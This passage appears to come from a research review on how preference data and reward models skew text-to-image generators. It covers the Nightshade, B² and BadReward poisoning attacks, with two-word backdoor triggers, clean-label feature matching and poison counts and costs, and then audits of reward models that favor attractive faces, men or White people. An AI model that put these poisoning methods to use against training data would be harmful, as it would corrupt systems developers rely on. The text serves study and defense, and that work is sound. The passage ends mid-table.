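Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Nightshade* that image generators train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but few of those pictures concern any one subject. In a popular dataset of 600 million images, over 92% of the concepts they examined were each linked by name to less than 0.04% of the images. An attacker targeting one concept has to outweigh only that small share. A few flipped labels can matter in a large preference dataset for the same reason.

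Shan and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 plainly mislabeled images, such as cats captioned as dogs, to corrupt one concept. They then altered harmless-looking images so that their features matched a different concept, much as BadReward does, and needed fewer than 100 for SDXL. The effect also spread to related ideas, so poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons. They presented the method as a defense for artists, since a company that ignores an artist's request not to use their work would risk damaging its own model.

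*Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes the other attack, B². Unlike Nightshade, which makes a generator draw the wrong thing and which users will notice, B² changes only what the prompt doesn't specify, so the picture still looks like a correct answer. The attacker generates images that show the bias and removes any mention of it from their captions. The trigger is a combination of two ordinary words, which makes it harder to find by trial and error.

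Naseh and colleagues used 400 poisoned images for each bias, which cost about $13 to $18. For prompts about a doctor reading, the share of images with a dark-skinned doctor rose from 18% to 81%. For cinematic images of a professor, the share of women rose from 9% to 69%. The two-word trigger was not completely precise. With only one of the words in the prompt, the share of female professors still rose from 15% to 49%. The bias weakened but did not disappear when they trained the generator further on as many as 50,000 clean images.

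B² did better than Nightshade in all 12 settings. Duan and colleagues report that BadReward beat B² in seven of those settings and tied in one. But they count the better of BadReward's DPO and GRPO results in each setting, and a real attacker usually can't choose how the developer trains. With DPO alone, BadReward beat B² in five settings, tied in one and lost in six. With GRPO alone, it won in three and lost in nine.

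| Attack | Average share of images with the target, 12 settings |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Nightshade | 70% |
| B² | 77% |
| BadReward with DPO | 73% |
| BadReward with GRPO | 67% |

The anime cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5 account for most of the gap between DPO and B². Without that setting, the two are nearly equal, at 78% and 79%, so poisoning preferences is roughly as effective as poisoning the pictures. Poisoning preferences is also slower with GRPO. Fine-tuning on the poisoned pictures raised the target above its starting level for every goal within the first 128 of 768 poisoned examples, while GRPO built up the effect gradually through many small differences in reward.

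The better reason for an attacker to choose preference data is that preference training comes last. Duan and colleagues argue that this training may weaken whatever the attacker planted during fine-tuning.

### Millions of labels that follow one rule

Cai and colleagues instead wanted to know whether developers could control the gender balance of a video generator's output through its preference data, and they worked openly with their own dataset.

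They started with FLUX-generated images of men and women doing 42 everyday activities, such as baking or reading, with each person described as belonging to one of seven ethnic groups. There were 100 images for each combination of activity, group and gender. They then paired men with women from the same group doing the same activity, under a prompt that said only "person". Pairing every man with every matching woman gives 42 × 7 × 100 × 100 = 2.94 million pairs, exactly the size of their dataset, so it probably contains fewer than 60,000 different images.

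The man always wins in one version of the dataset, and the woman always wins in the other. No annotator judged these pairs. Cai and colleagues also added 537,660 pairs from HPDv2, the dataset behind HPS v2, to include more images without faces. The gender rule decided about 85% of the labels in the combined dataset.

When images with the chosen attribute win every pair, a larger reward bonus for that attribute always fits the labels better under the Bradley-Terry rule, so no bonus fits best. The bonus's final size depends on when training stops and on the other pairs in the training data.

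Cai and colleagues trained one reward model on each version, starting from CLIP. They then used each reward model to tune the same video generator so that its frames scored higher.

| | Gender score of reward model | Gender score of video generator | Share of videos showing men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.07 (CLIP) | 0.80 | 90% |
| Man-preferred | 1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Woman-preferred | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

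The two gender scores use different scales. For a reward model, the score is the average reward for images of men minus the average for images of women, in standard deviations. For the generator, it is the number of videos showing men minus the number showing women, divided by the total. On both scales, zero means no difference. The video prompts gave an ethnic group but no gender, and three vision-language models classified the people in the videos.

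The woman-preferred labels had three times the effect of the man-preferred ones in percentage points, mostly because the generator already showed men 90% of the time and had little room to go higher. Measured by the odds of showing a man, the two effects are almost equal: each changed the odds about fivefold, in opposite directions.

In the second result, men still appeared in about two thirds of the videos. Cai and colleagues describe this as a strong shift toward a preference for women, but "a reduced preference for men" would be more accurate. The share of men also varied by group. The tuned generator showed a man 55% of the time when the prompt asked for an East Asian person, and about 70% of the time when it asked for a Black or Middle Eastern person.

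The reward models are less symmetrical than their training data. Compared with CLIP, one moved 1.60 toward men and the other only 0.67 toward women. The cause is unclear. The added HPDv2 pairs could have pulled both models toward men, because an existing reward model trained on HPDv2 favors men by 0.60, but they shouldn't have that effect if they do contain few faces.

A reward model's average score also poorly predicts its effect on a generator. HPSv2.1, an existing reward model with a gender score of only −0.10, brought the same video generator down to 0.23, further than the model built to favor women did.

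### Sabotage or repair?

Duan and colleagues changed a small part of the data, and a reviewer could read thousands of pairs without finding a pattern. But anyone who asked the finished generator for a few pictures of an attractive lady would probably see the result. A reviewer would spot the rule in Cai and colleagues' data within minutes, but relabeling that exaggerates an existing imbalance can be hard to detect from the output. In 50 videos, their man-preferred generator would show about 49 men where the original showed 45.

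They also require different levels of access. An outsider who can get 900 pairs into a dataset could try the triggered attack. Only someone who controls most of the dataset, such as the developer or a vendor, can relabel it wholesale. The same relabeling, resulting in the same reward model, would be poisoning if a vendor did it secretly but a design decision if the developer did it openly.

Cai and colleagues recommend using the woman-preferred version to correct generators that show too many men. They acknowledge that the same method could deliberately exclude a group, and they urge developers to consult the people affected before deciding what fair representation means. Naseh and colleagues also note that their poisoning method could make pictures of some professions more representative.

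Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the generator's existing bias. In theory, it would only preserve that bias, because in the exact solution for RLHF, a reward that ignores gender leaves the odds of each gender unchanged, other things being equal. That is still a good reason to want something stronger than a neutral reward.

If a reward always favors women, nothing stops the generator at an even split. Cai and colleagues suggest mixing man-preferred and woman-preferred labels until the generator's output is balanced, but the mixture may be hard to get right. For a generator that initially shows men 90% of the time, the RLHF formula with β at 0.1 gives an even split when women win about 55.5% of the pairs. If they win 60%, the generator shows women 86% of the time. Cai and colleagues used a different training method, so these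 figures don't apply to their generator, but they show how sensitive the gender balance can be to the mixture of labels.

A more direct method is to reward balance itself. *HoloFair* (2026) introduces Fair-GRPO, which counts how often each group appears among the images for a prompt and gives each image a reward based on that count. With two groups, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is:

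reward for an image showing group k = log((N − N_k) / N_k)

N is the number of images and N_k is the number that show group k. If nine out of ten images show men, each image of a man gets a reward of −2.2 and the image of a woman gets +2.2. With five of each, every reward is zero and neither group is favored. If women become the majority, the rewards favor images of men.

Ordinary preference pairs can't express the goal of a balanced mix of images, because each label only records which of two images is better. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) points out that this kind of fairness is a property of the whole distribution of outputs, not of any single image. The study trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium toward an even mix of perceived race and gender, using 1,080 prompts that describe people without specifying their appearance.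 It also tracks PickScore and other quality measures, since a more balanced generator might produce worse images or follow prompts less closely.

Rewarding balance removes the need to tune a mixture of labels, but it relies on an automatic classifier to decide which group each person appears to belong to. If the classifier often mistakes one group for another, training will balance the classifier's counts rather than the mix of people viewers see.

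## How do prompts, instructions and annotators skew data that nobody attacked?

Sincere votes can still produce a skewed reward model, because the votes depend on which prompts and image generators researchers choose, what they ask annotators and whom they hire. The best-documented example is a preference for attractive faces. People rank these faces higher even when asked to judge image quality, and most reward models tested so far also score them higher.

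### How five image datasets came about

The reward models PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2, HPSv3 and MPS each learned from a different dataset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained MPS, a model from the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, on a dataset called MHP. Several of the five datasets draw on DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion.

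| Dataset (reward model) | Prompts | Images | Instructions | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | The app users' own | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | Pick the image you prefer, or declare a tie | 6,394 users, reached through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit |
| ImageRewardDB (ImageReward) | 8,878 from DiffusionDB, chosen for variety | Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB | Judge match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | Staff of an annotation company, 95.8% with college-level education |
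| HPDv2 (HPS v2) | DiffusionDB prompts after a rewrite by ChatGPT, plus photo captions | Four generators and real photos (training set) | Judge "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" | 57 contractors: 32 women and 25 men, mostly under 35 |
| HPDv3 (HPSv3) | HPDv2's prompts, AI-written photo captions, Midjourney users' prompts | 16 generators and real photos | Judge aesthetics, match with the prompt and coherence | 9 to 19 people per pair, plus Midjourney users' own choices |
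| MHP (MPS) | DiffusionDB, the prompt site PromptHero and a platform for designers, plus extra prompts from GPT-4 | Nine generators, with a third of the images from Kuaishou's own | Score aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality | 170 crowd workers, three per pair |

The effects of these choices last because researchers keep reusing the data. *FestDPO* (2026), for example, uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs.

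### Credit for whatever differs

The prompt largely determines which attributes a reward model can learn as shortcuts. When the prompt is "an old fisherman", glasses may appear in only one of the two images. If an annotator prefers that image for another reason, the model may still learn to favor glasses. Adding "with glasses" to the prompt should prevent this, because both images would then show them and the label would not depend on them.

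This is more likely when the two images in a pair come from different generators, as they do in every HPDv2 pair and 80% of MHP pairs. Suppose the better of two generators wins 80% of comparisons, whatever it draws. Suppose also that it gives glasses to 30% of its fishermen, while the weaker one gives them to 10%. When only one man in a pair wears glasses, the better generator drew him 79% of the time. The man with glasses therefore wins 68% of these pairs, even though no annotator cares about glasses.

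A reward model that could detect only glasses would give them a bonus of 0.74 points. The bonus would drop to zero if the model could also measure sharpness, anatomy and everything else that annotators noticed, because those qualities would explain all the wins. Real reward models give a bonus somewhere between the two.

In Pick-a-Pic, the two images often differ in guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the generator. Kirstain and colleagues found that images made at a scale of 9 usually beat those made at 3, so a reward model trained on these pairs can also learn to reward side effects of a high setting. The winning image stays for the next comparison, and users made an average of about 15 choices per prompt, so a single image that suits one user's taste can win many pairs.

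A few popular prompts can also make up a large share of a dataset. Wu, Hao and colleagues, who built HPDv2, calculated that under 5% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts occur more than 50 times, but these prompts account for 35% of its examples. PickScore's training gives repeated prompts less weight, but a developer who runs DPO on the raw pairs would have to add that correction.

Cleaning the prompts can also skew the data. About 28.5% of DiffusionDB's prompts include the word "artstation", the name of a website for artists, and 15% name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. A generator that never trained on such pictures may not respond to these words and could lose comparisons for that reason. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove the style words, but one of their examples shows it removing part of the subject too. The original prompt asked for a Star Wars portrait of the actor Robert Redford,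 and the rewritten one mentions only the Star Wars character, so an image would no longer get credit for capturing Redford's face.

Zhang and colleagues tried to balance their prompts by subject. They used GPT-4 to write more prompts for rare categories, which raised the total from 52,057 to 66,389. This keeps pictures of people from crowding out animals or landscapes, but it does not control which people the generators draw.

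### Sexual images from harmless prompts

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion to score highly on either PickScore or HPS v2. After tuning on PickScore, they saw more "NSFW" (mostly sexual) images, even from harmless prompts. They attribute this to the many sexual prompts in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore.

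The explanation is plausible because a revealing picture tends to win when the user wanted one, and part of that advantage can carry over to cases when the user didn't. HPDv2 has fewer prompts for revealing pictures because its prompts went through an automatic filter and then the safety checker of the image generator DALL·E 2.

But Jena and colleagues mention the result only in an appendix, without figures, and the two datasets also differ in their annotators, instructions and generators. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) repeats the point more cautiously, saying that tuning on PickScore may cause the effect.

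In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) examined the images that users preferred in ten random samples of 1,000 rows each from Pick-a-Pic. They used an object detector to list what the images contained and which things appeared together. They found child sexual abuse material, pornography, and sexualized images of women and children, including some from prompts that did not explicitly ask for such content. The dataset's makers had filtered prompts by keyword, which cannot catch an image whose prompt contains no suspicious words. When the researchers reported the rows, the makers took the dataset offline.

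Illegal material in the dataset is serious whatever a reward model learns from it. The audit covered only winning images, so it cannot show whether training on the data also makes a reward model favor sexual images. That would require comparing winners with losers, because if both images in a pair are equally sexual, the label does not favor sexual content.

### What the instructions reward

HPDv2's annotators had instructions to rank a clear, attractive image above a badly distorted one, even if the distorted one matched the prompt better. In one example, for a prompt requesting a cat with two horns, a well-drawn cat with elf ears ranks above a cat with severe structural flaws. ImageRewardDB's guide also puts fidelity and harmlessness ahead of matching the prompt in most cases.

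These are reasonable rules for choosing between two flawed images, but a reward model trained on the results may learn to trade accuracy for beauty more generally. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes does this, although their users had no such rule.

### Whose taste the labels record

Wu and colleagues published the gender, age and education of their annotators as a group but did not record who labelled which pair, so nobody can check whether, for example, older annotators chose differently. Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user IDs, so a researcher could see whether a few people cast most of the votes, but not who those people were.

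HPDv2's training set also depends heavily on individual annotators. Each group of four images had one annotator, whose ranking yielded six pairs. Fifty people did the labelling, so each supplied about 12,900 of the 645,090 comparisons on average. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may reflect these annotators' biases.

Quality checks can narrow the range of tastes further. Xu and colleagues rejected applicants who disagreed too much with the researchers and other annotators. Zhang and colleagues disqualified people who differed too much from the majority. For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues required annotators to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Such checks remove careful annotators with unusual preferences along with careless ones.

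Filtering by agreement can have a stronger effect. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, and trained HPSv3 only on pairs where the annotators' confidence exceeded 95% (apart from the Midjourney data, which came with its users' choices). They present high agreement as a sign of reliable labels. Filtering this way reduces random mistakes, but it can also magnify the majority's taste.

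Suppose that 60% of people prefer portraits with glasses, that nine random people judge each pair, and that the filter keeps only unanimous pairs. All nine choose the glasses in 1% of pairs, and all nine reject them in 0.03%. Glasses then win 97% of the pairs that remain, so a taste that 40% of people don't share looks almost universal in the filtered data. The reward bonus for glasses that best fits the data rises from 0.41 points to 3.65, nine times as much. Few such pairs survive, so the rest of the dataset may dilute the effect.

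### Attractive faces and image quality

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested one such taste directly in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They recruited 51 people online and analyzed the answers of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The researchers told participants that AI had generated all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities from CelebA-HQ, a public dataset. Participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

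The main test compares only the two real photographs in each set. Neither has generation errors, so someone judging image quality should have little reason to favor the more attractive person. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the aesthetic wording (p = 0.0006) and the fidelity wording (p = 0.0018). These p-values do not measure the size of the effect.

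Choosing the more attractive face is a legitimate answer to the aesthetic wording, but it becomes a problem when a developer treats the resulting score as a measure of image quality. The fidelity result is more troubling because those participants were not asked about aesthetics.

The fidelity wording produced a smaller bias than the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028), but the test was one-sided, so it looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only 47 people split between the two wordings, this is promising but not strong evidence that better instructions help.

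The study has other weaknesses. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so putting a face first may have led them to rate it higher. Celebrity photographs also vary in lighting, makeup and retouching, which could make both the person and the photograph look better. Fame is a less likely explanation, since familiar faces did not rank significantly higher.

Mannering and colleagues checked that none of the photographs carried the dataset's "blurry" label. They also ran a detector of AI images, which in 87 of the 100 sets rated the real photographs, on average, as more likely to be real than the generated faces. But that check only compares photographs with generated faces, and the main test depends on the photographs being equal to one another in quality.

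### A simulated leaderboard

The researchers then used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard with two competitors, real photographs and AI-generated faces. They picked one image of each kind from each set according to its attractiveness rating, and ran the simulation 10,000 times.

| Match-up | Average attractiveness, real / AI | Final Elo rating, real / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real faces against more attractive AI faces | 34.1 / 67.9 | 1438 / 1562 |
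| More attractive real faces against less attractive AI faces | 63.5 / 53.7 | 1506 / 1494 |

The more attractive side won both match-ups. A lead of 124 Elo points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons, and a lead of 12 points to about 52%. The second lead is smaller partly because the two sides were closer in attractiveness. Among participants given the fidelity wording, the AI faces still led by 3 points in the second match-up.

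Mannering and colleagues say they have shown a potential vulnerability, not measured how distorted real leaderboards are. They chose the match-ups to bring out the effect, and visitors to a real leaderboard also ask for landscapes, logos and cartoons.

### The same taste in reward models

To test reward models, the researchers took 100 faces from CelebA-HQ and used an image editor to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as "attractive", "young" or "wearing hat". They made four edits per attribute for each face, 16,000 images in all, and measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of the edit.

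| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st, about level with "pointy nose" |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

"Attractive" was not among the five strongest correlates for CLIP, the starting point for several of these models. This suggests that the preference came from training on human choices.

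All the images in this test had the caption "a photo of a face". More detailed captions generally weakened the correlation, and eliminated it for ImageReward. Mannering and colleagues think ImageReward may be less affected because its instructions to annotators emphasized personal taste the least. That fits the wording experiment, but ImageReward's annotators also rated every image separately before ranking any. Its prompts, images and underlying network differ from the others' too, and comparing five models isn't enough to tell which difference matters.

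Editing a face to look more attractive may also change its age, its makeup or the quality of the image, so the researchers also scored unedited photographs. They used HPSv3 because its training data included real photographs as well as generated images. Attractiveness had a correlation of 0.35 with the score in each of two datasets, accounting for about 12% of the variation. In a regression on CelebA-HQ's attributes, "attractive" was the strongest predictor of the score.

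### What happens to the generated faces

Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator with PickScore. They measured the results with a separate network that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how attractive people would find a face. For both generators, predicted attractiveness tended to rise over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more often female.

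Noise optimization produced a more striking result. After 20 steps with HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α. It rose from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo, which had followed the prompt less well to begin with. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account and should have penalized this change, but its scores went up. A user who wants an ordinary or unattractive face may therefore be unable to get one.

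In a smaller test with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female during noise optimization and only three changed the other way. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The shift toward female faces agrees with the experiment by Cai and colleagues, in which tuning a video generator on HPSv2.1 made it show many more women. When the researchers tuned the face generator on PickScore, some non-white faces also became white. *Bias at the End of the Score*, by Abdel Magid and colleagues, examines this kind of effect more systematically.

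The attractiveness figures depend on the predictor, which agreed with human labels 81% of the time on held-out celebrity photographs. Its training labels came from particular groups of raters, and it may treat youth, makeup or smooth skin as attractiveness. Tuning removed visible flaws, which could raise the predictions without changing the person's features. But a rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large to dismiss as noise, and the sample images show the same change.

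### Adjusting the scores

The researchers also tried to remove the preference from existing reward models without retraining them. They add a correction to each score:

corrected score = original score + b × predicted attractiveness + c

The numbers b and c are the same for every image from a given generator. If a reward model favors attractive faces, b is negative, so the most attractive faces lose the most points. The researchers choose b and c to minimize this loss:

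loss = squared change in the scores + λ × mutual information

Mutual information measures how much the corrected score reveals about a face's attractiveness, and is zero when the score reveals nothing about it. λ sets how much weight the correction gives to lowering mutual information compared with keeping the scores close to the originals. The correction is meant for prompts that don't mention attractiveness, since a user who asks for an attractive face should get one.

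For each of five generators, Mannering and colleagues fitted the correction on 1,000 images and tested it on another 9,000. With HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correlation weakened in all 20 combinations of reward model and generator, to at most 0.11.

This correction is simple, but its test is easy to pass because the same network both supplies the correction and measures its success. If the network wrongly rates one group's faces as less attractive, the correction will give that group an undeserved advantage. The researchers did not test whether the corrected scores better match people's judgments of image quality, or whether a generator trained on them would stop making faces more attractive. They consider the effect of wording the more durable finding, because better instructions could reduce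 the bias before anyone trains a reward model.

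## Do image reward models favour some people over others?

Most audits have found image reward models that score comparable pictures of different people unequally, but the audits disagree about which people get higher scores. The evidence is firmer for gender than for race, where two studies of the HPS models got opposite results. A model's scores also poorly predict what happens when a developer uses them to steer an image generator.

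### What optimization does to people

Abdel Magid and colleagues ran noise optimization for 100 steps on three fast image generators and compared the person in each picture before and after.

To measure sexualization, they wrote prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", covering two genders, six ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations. An automatic classifier rated the NSFW content of each image as neutral, low, medium or high. With PickScore as the reward, the share of images rated above neutral rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the visible person that was bare skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

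This result is fairly solid because the prompt stated the person's gender, each image served as its own comparison, and two different measurements agreed. It also quantifies the effect that Jena and colleagues reported. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may flag women more readily than men, but a constant tendency to do so would raise the count both before and after optimization.

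The race experiment was harder to set up because it needed pictures of people whose race and gender the prompt didn't mention. The generators seldom draw a Black woman when asked for a doctor, so the researchers searched for starting noise that would produce one. They made three reference pictures for each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation. They then adjusted the noise for 400 steps, guided by a CLIP network that compared the output with the references and with phrases such as "Black female doctor". Starting from the adjusted noise, they optimized it for a reward model with a prompt that named only the occupation.

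To label race, they used another CLIP network and the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits of people who reported their own race and gender. They averaged the network's features over the portraits of each group, then assigned each generated person to the group with the closest average.

| Reward model | Non-White people who became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

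People who started out White nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also turned over 39% of the women into men, and CLIP over 26%.

The direction of the reward affects these changes. When Abdel Magid and colleagues reversed the objective, so that optimization lowered the score, non-White people mostly kept their race. With HPS and ImageReward, more of the other people became Black. The generators may still account for part of the 89%, because they draw White people by default and the starting noise came from a long search for something else. Almost any further adjustment might undo that search.

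### Can CLIP judge a model built on CLIP?

The race labels may also be unreliable, because a CLIP network assigned them, and HPS and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Noise optimization sometimes raises a score by exploiting a network's mistakes, and related networks may make the same mistakes. In the clean-label attack by Duan and colleagues, an image of a man without glasses had nearly the same network features as an image of a man with glasses. An optimized image might likewise acquire the network features of a White face while looking much the same to a person as it did before.

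That can't be the whole explanation. ImageReward builds on a different network, BLIP, and it still turned 76% of the non-White people White. CLIP is the most closely connected to the labels, yet it produced the smallest shift of the three, although each reward had a different weight, so they may not have had equal influence on the images. People's appearance also plainly changes in the example images.

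The percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect. The method must place everyone in one of four groups, and bright lighting and retouching might move a face closer to the White average whatever the person's race. Automatic labels are generally less reliable for race than for gender. When Cai and colleagues compared the combined labels of three vision-language models with human judgments of 400 videos, the correlation was 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity.

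### How reward models score matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues then scored counterfactual images, which are meant to differ only in an attribute such as race or gender. One of their three collections contains synthetic faces, and the other two show people at work and in other settings. They paired each image with prompts such as "a photo of a friendly person" or "a photo of a nurse".

They analyzed the scores in two ways. Their regression fits this equation separately for each reward model, image collection and prompt:

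score ≈ b0 + b1 × race + b2 × gender + b3 × (race × gender)

They rescaled the scores so that one unit is one standard deviation. If pictures of women average 0.3 for the nurse prompt and pictures of men average −0.1, the gender coefficient b2 is 0.4. The last term lets that gap differ between races. If the reward model's scores depended only on image quality, and the pictures were matched, every coefficient except b0 would be close to zero.

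The ranking method orders the images in each matched set by score, with rank 1 for the highest, and the researchers average the ranks for each racial group. This detects small but consistent preferences. But scores of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 produce the same ranks as scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1, so a developer cannot judge from an average rank how much the preference matters.

In the regression, the gender gaps were largest for prompts about occupations. On average, 27 of the 30 prompts with the widest gaps named a job, though that number depends partly on how many prompts named jobs overall. For a given job, reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of those jobs in US labor statistics. The gaps were smaller when the picture included a uniform or a workplace.

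This pattern may come more from CLIP's training data than from preference data. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and most of the nurses in them may have been women, so a picture of a woman may match the word "nurse" better. A reward model built on CLIP would start with that association before any preference training. But how often women and men appear in each job doesn't explain everything, because the models also scored men higher for a substantial number of jobs that mostly women do, with no matching tendency to score women higher for jobs that mostly men do.

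HPS and ImageReward ranked White people first and Asian people last, even for prompts with words like "dishonest". CLIP generally ranked Black people last. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to judge whether the picture shows what the text describes, ranked White people first for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones. VQAScore's result looks most like a stereotype, because a general preference for pictures of White people would appear with both kinds of prompt.

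Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that the matched images often also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. An image editor that always gave one group a duller background would produce a consistent ranking that had nothing to do with race. The pattern recurs across three collections, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Do the datasets favor White people?

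Cai and colleagues looked for the same kind of skew at each stage, from preference datasets to reward models to generated videos. They sometimes claim more in the text than their tables support.

The study first examined two image preference datasets, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. To measure gender preference, it took pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman, and counted how often each won for a range of everyday activities. Men won more often in 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, while women won more often in 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic.

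Comparing men and women within the same pair is a sensible method, but these counts are small. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. So there is some evidence that HPDv2 favors men but hardly any that Pick-a-Pic favors women. Counting activities also weights an activity with a few pairs the same as one with thousands.

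For ethnicity they used a different measure, each group's share of the people in preferred images. White people made up 43% in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, which they call a strong preference for White people. But they don't compare those figures with the share of White people in the whole dataset, so the figures aren't evidence of what annotators prefer. If 43% of all the people in HPDv2 were White, its annotators showed no preference, and if 60% were, they favoured other groups. The figures do show that a reward model is trained on more preferred images of White people than of any other group, which may affect what it learns.

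### From scores to videos

Next, Cai and colleagues used existing reward models to score their FLUX images of people from seven ethnic groups. They used three of those models to tune the video generator from their experiment with gendered labels. The gender score is again in standard deviations and is positive when men score higher. The third column converts their ethnicity score into a share, which would be 14.3% if the reward model treated all seven groups equally.

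| Reward model | Gender score | White people's share of the reward | Videos showing men, after tuning | Videos showing White people, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | – | 90% | 89% |
| CLIP | −0.07 | 16.1% | – | – |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 10.1% | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 12.4% | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 15.0% | 69% | 88% |

The clearest finding is that the score rises from −0.07 in CLIP to 0.60 in HPSv2.0. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.60 means a random picture of a man scores higher than a random picture of a woman about two thirds of the time. HPSv2.0 is CLIP fine-tuned on HPDv2, so the preference for men probably came from that training. HPSv2.1 and PickScore slightly favour women, but neither differs significantly from CLIP, so there is little support for the claim that their preferences match their training data. The training data for HPSv2.1 also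 isn't public.

The ethnicity scores seem to have barely changed. On an index of how evenly the seven groups share the reward, CLIP scores 0.8495 and HPSv2.0 scores 0.8492. Cai and colleagues describe this as a loss of diversity, but the difference is not statistically significant for any of the three reward models.

The ethnicity and gender scores are on different scales, however. The ethnicity scores are shares, calculated by applying the softmax function to each group's average reward, so each share is proportional to e^reward. This makes gaps look smaller. HPSv2.0 gives Middle Eastern people 17.4% and White people 10.1%, so their average rewards differ by about log(17.4/10.1), or 0.54 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the gender gap. Some of this gap may be chance, because it is the widest of 21 between seven groups, but CLIP's widest gap was only about 0.35 standard deviations.

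CLIP gave White people the highest average of the seven groups, but HPSv2.0 gave them the lowest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reward model inherited a preference for White people from its dataset. It also conflicts with the ranking by Abdel Magid and colleagues, in which HPS put White people first. The version of HPS is unlikely to explain the conflict, since HPSv2.1 also gives White people less than an equal share. The two rankings used different images and prompts, and the details that appear with each group may differ too. If FLUX adds distinctive clothes or surroundings when a prompt asks for a Middle Eastern person, those details could raise the score.

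The mismatch between scores and videos also appears in reward models other than HPSv2.1. HPSv2.0 has by far the strongest gender preference, but optimizing for it changed the odds of showing a man by a factor of only 2.4. PickScore and HPSv2.1 have almost no measured preference, yet optimizing for them changed the odds by factors of 4.2 and 5.8, both toward women. This may be because optimization can change features that hardly vary in the test images. Mannering and colleagues found that HPSv2.1 rewards attractive faces and that optimizing for it made many male faces female, an effect that would not show up in a test using pictures of equally attractive men and women.

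The same reward model can have a different effect in a different system. The video generator T2V-Turbo was trained with HPSv2.1 and two models that compare videos with text. It shows men in 92% of videos, up from 88% for the generator it started from.

The published ethnicity scores for the videos can mislead. Cai and colleagues subtract an equal share from each group's actual share, but they calculate the equal share from only the groups that appear. When fewer groups appear, the equal share is larger and the score for White people falls. They say that HPSv2.1 improved the balance for White people, but the White share rose from 89% to 93%. None of the three reward models significantly changed the diversity of the videos, which was very low from the start.

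They also warn that tuning makes stereotypes more persistent, because a person's apparent gender changes less from frame to frame. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos with the same gender label in every frame rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. But this is mostly an ordinary improvement in quality, since viewers expect a person to stay the same throughout a video.

### Changing only the skin

Comparing pictures of different people always leaves some doubt about what else differs. To avoid this, Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made the skin in each picture lighter or darker in small steps, left the other pixels alone, and recorded how the score changed from the original. The images were 54 synthetic pictures generated by SDXL and 210 photographs of real faces.

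The four models were PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which scores a picture without a prompt. The asymmetry in the table is negative when darkening the skin scores better than lightening it. The last two columns give the shift in skin tone when each model chose the best of four candidates, measured in degrees on a standard scale used by dermatologists. Negative shifts are towards darker skin.

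| Model | Asymmetry, synthetic | Asymmetry, real | Best-of-four shift, synthetic | Best-of-four shift, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
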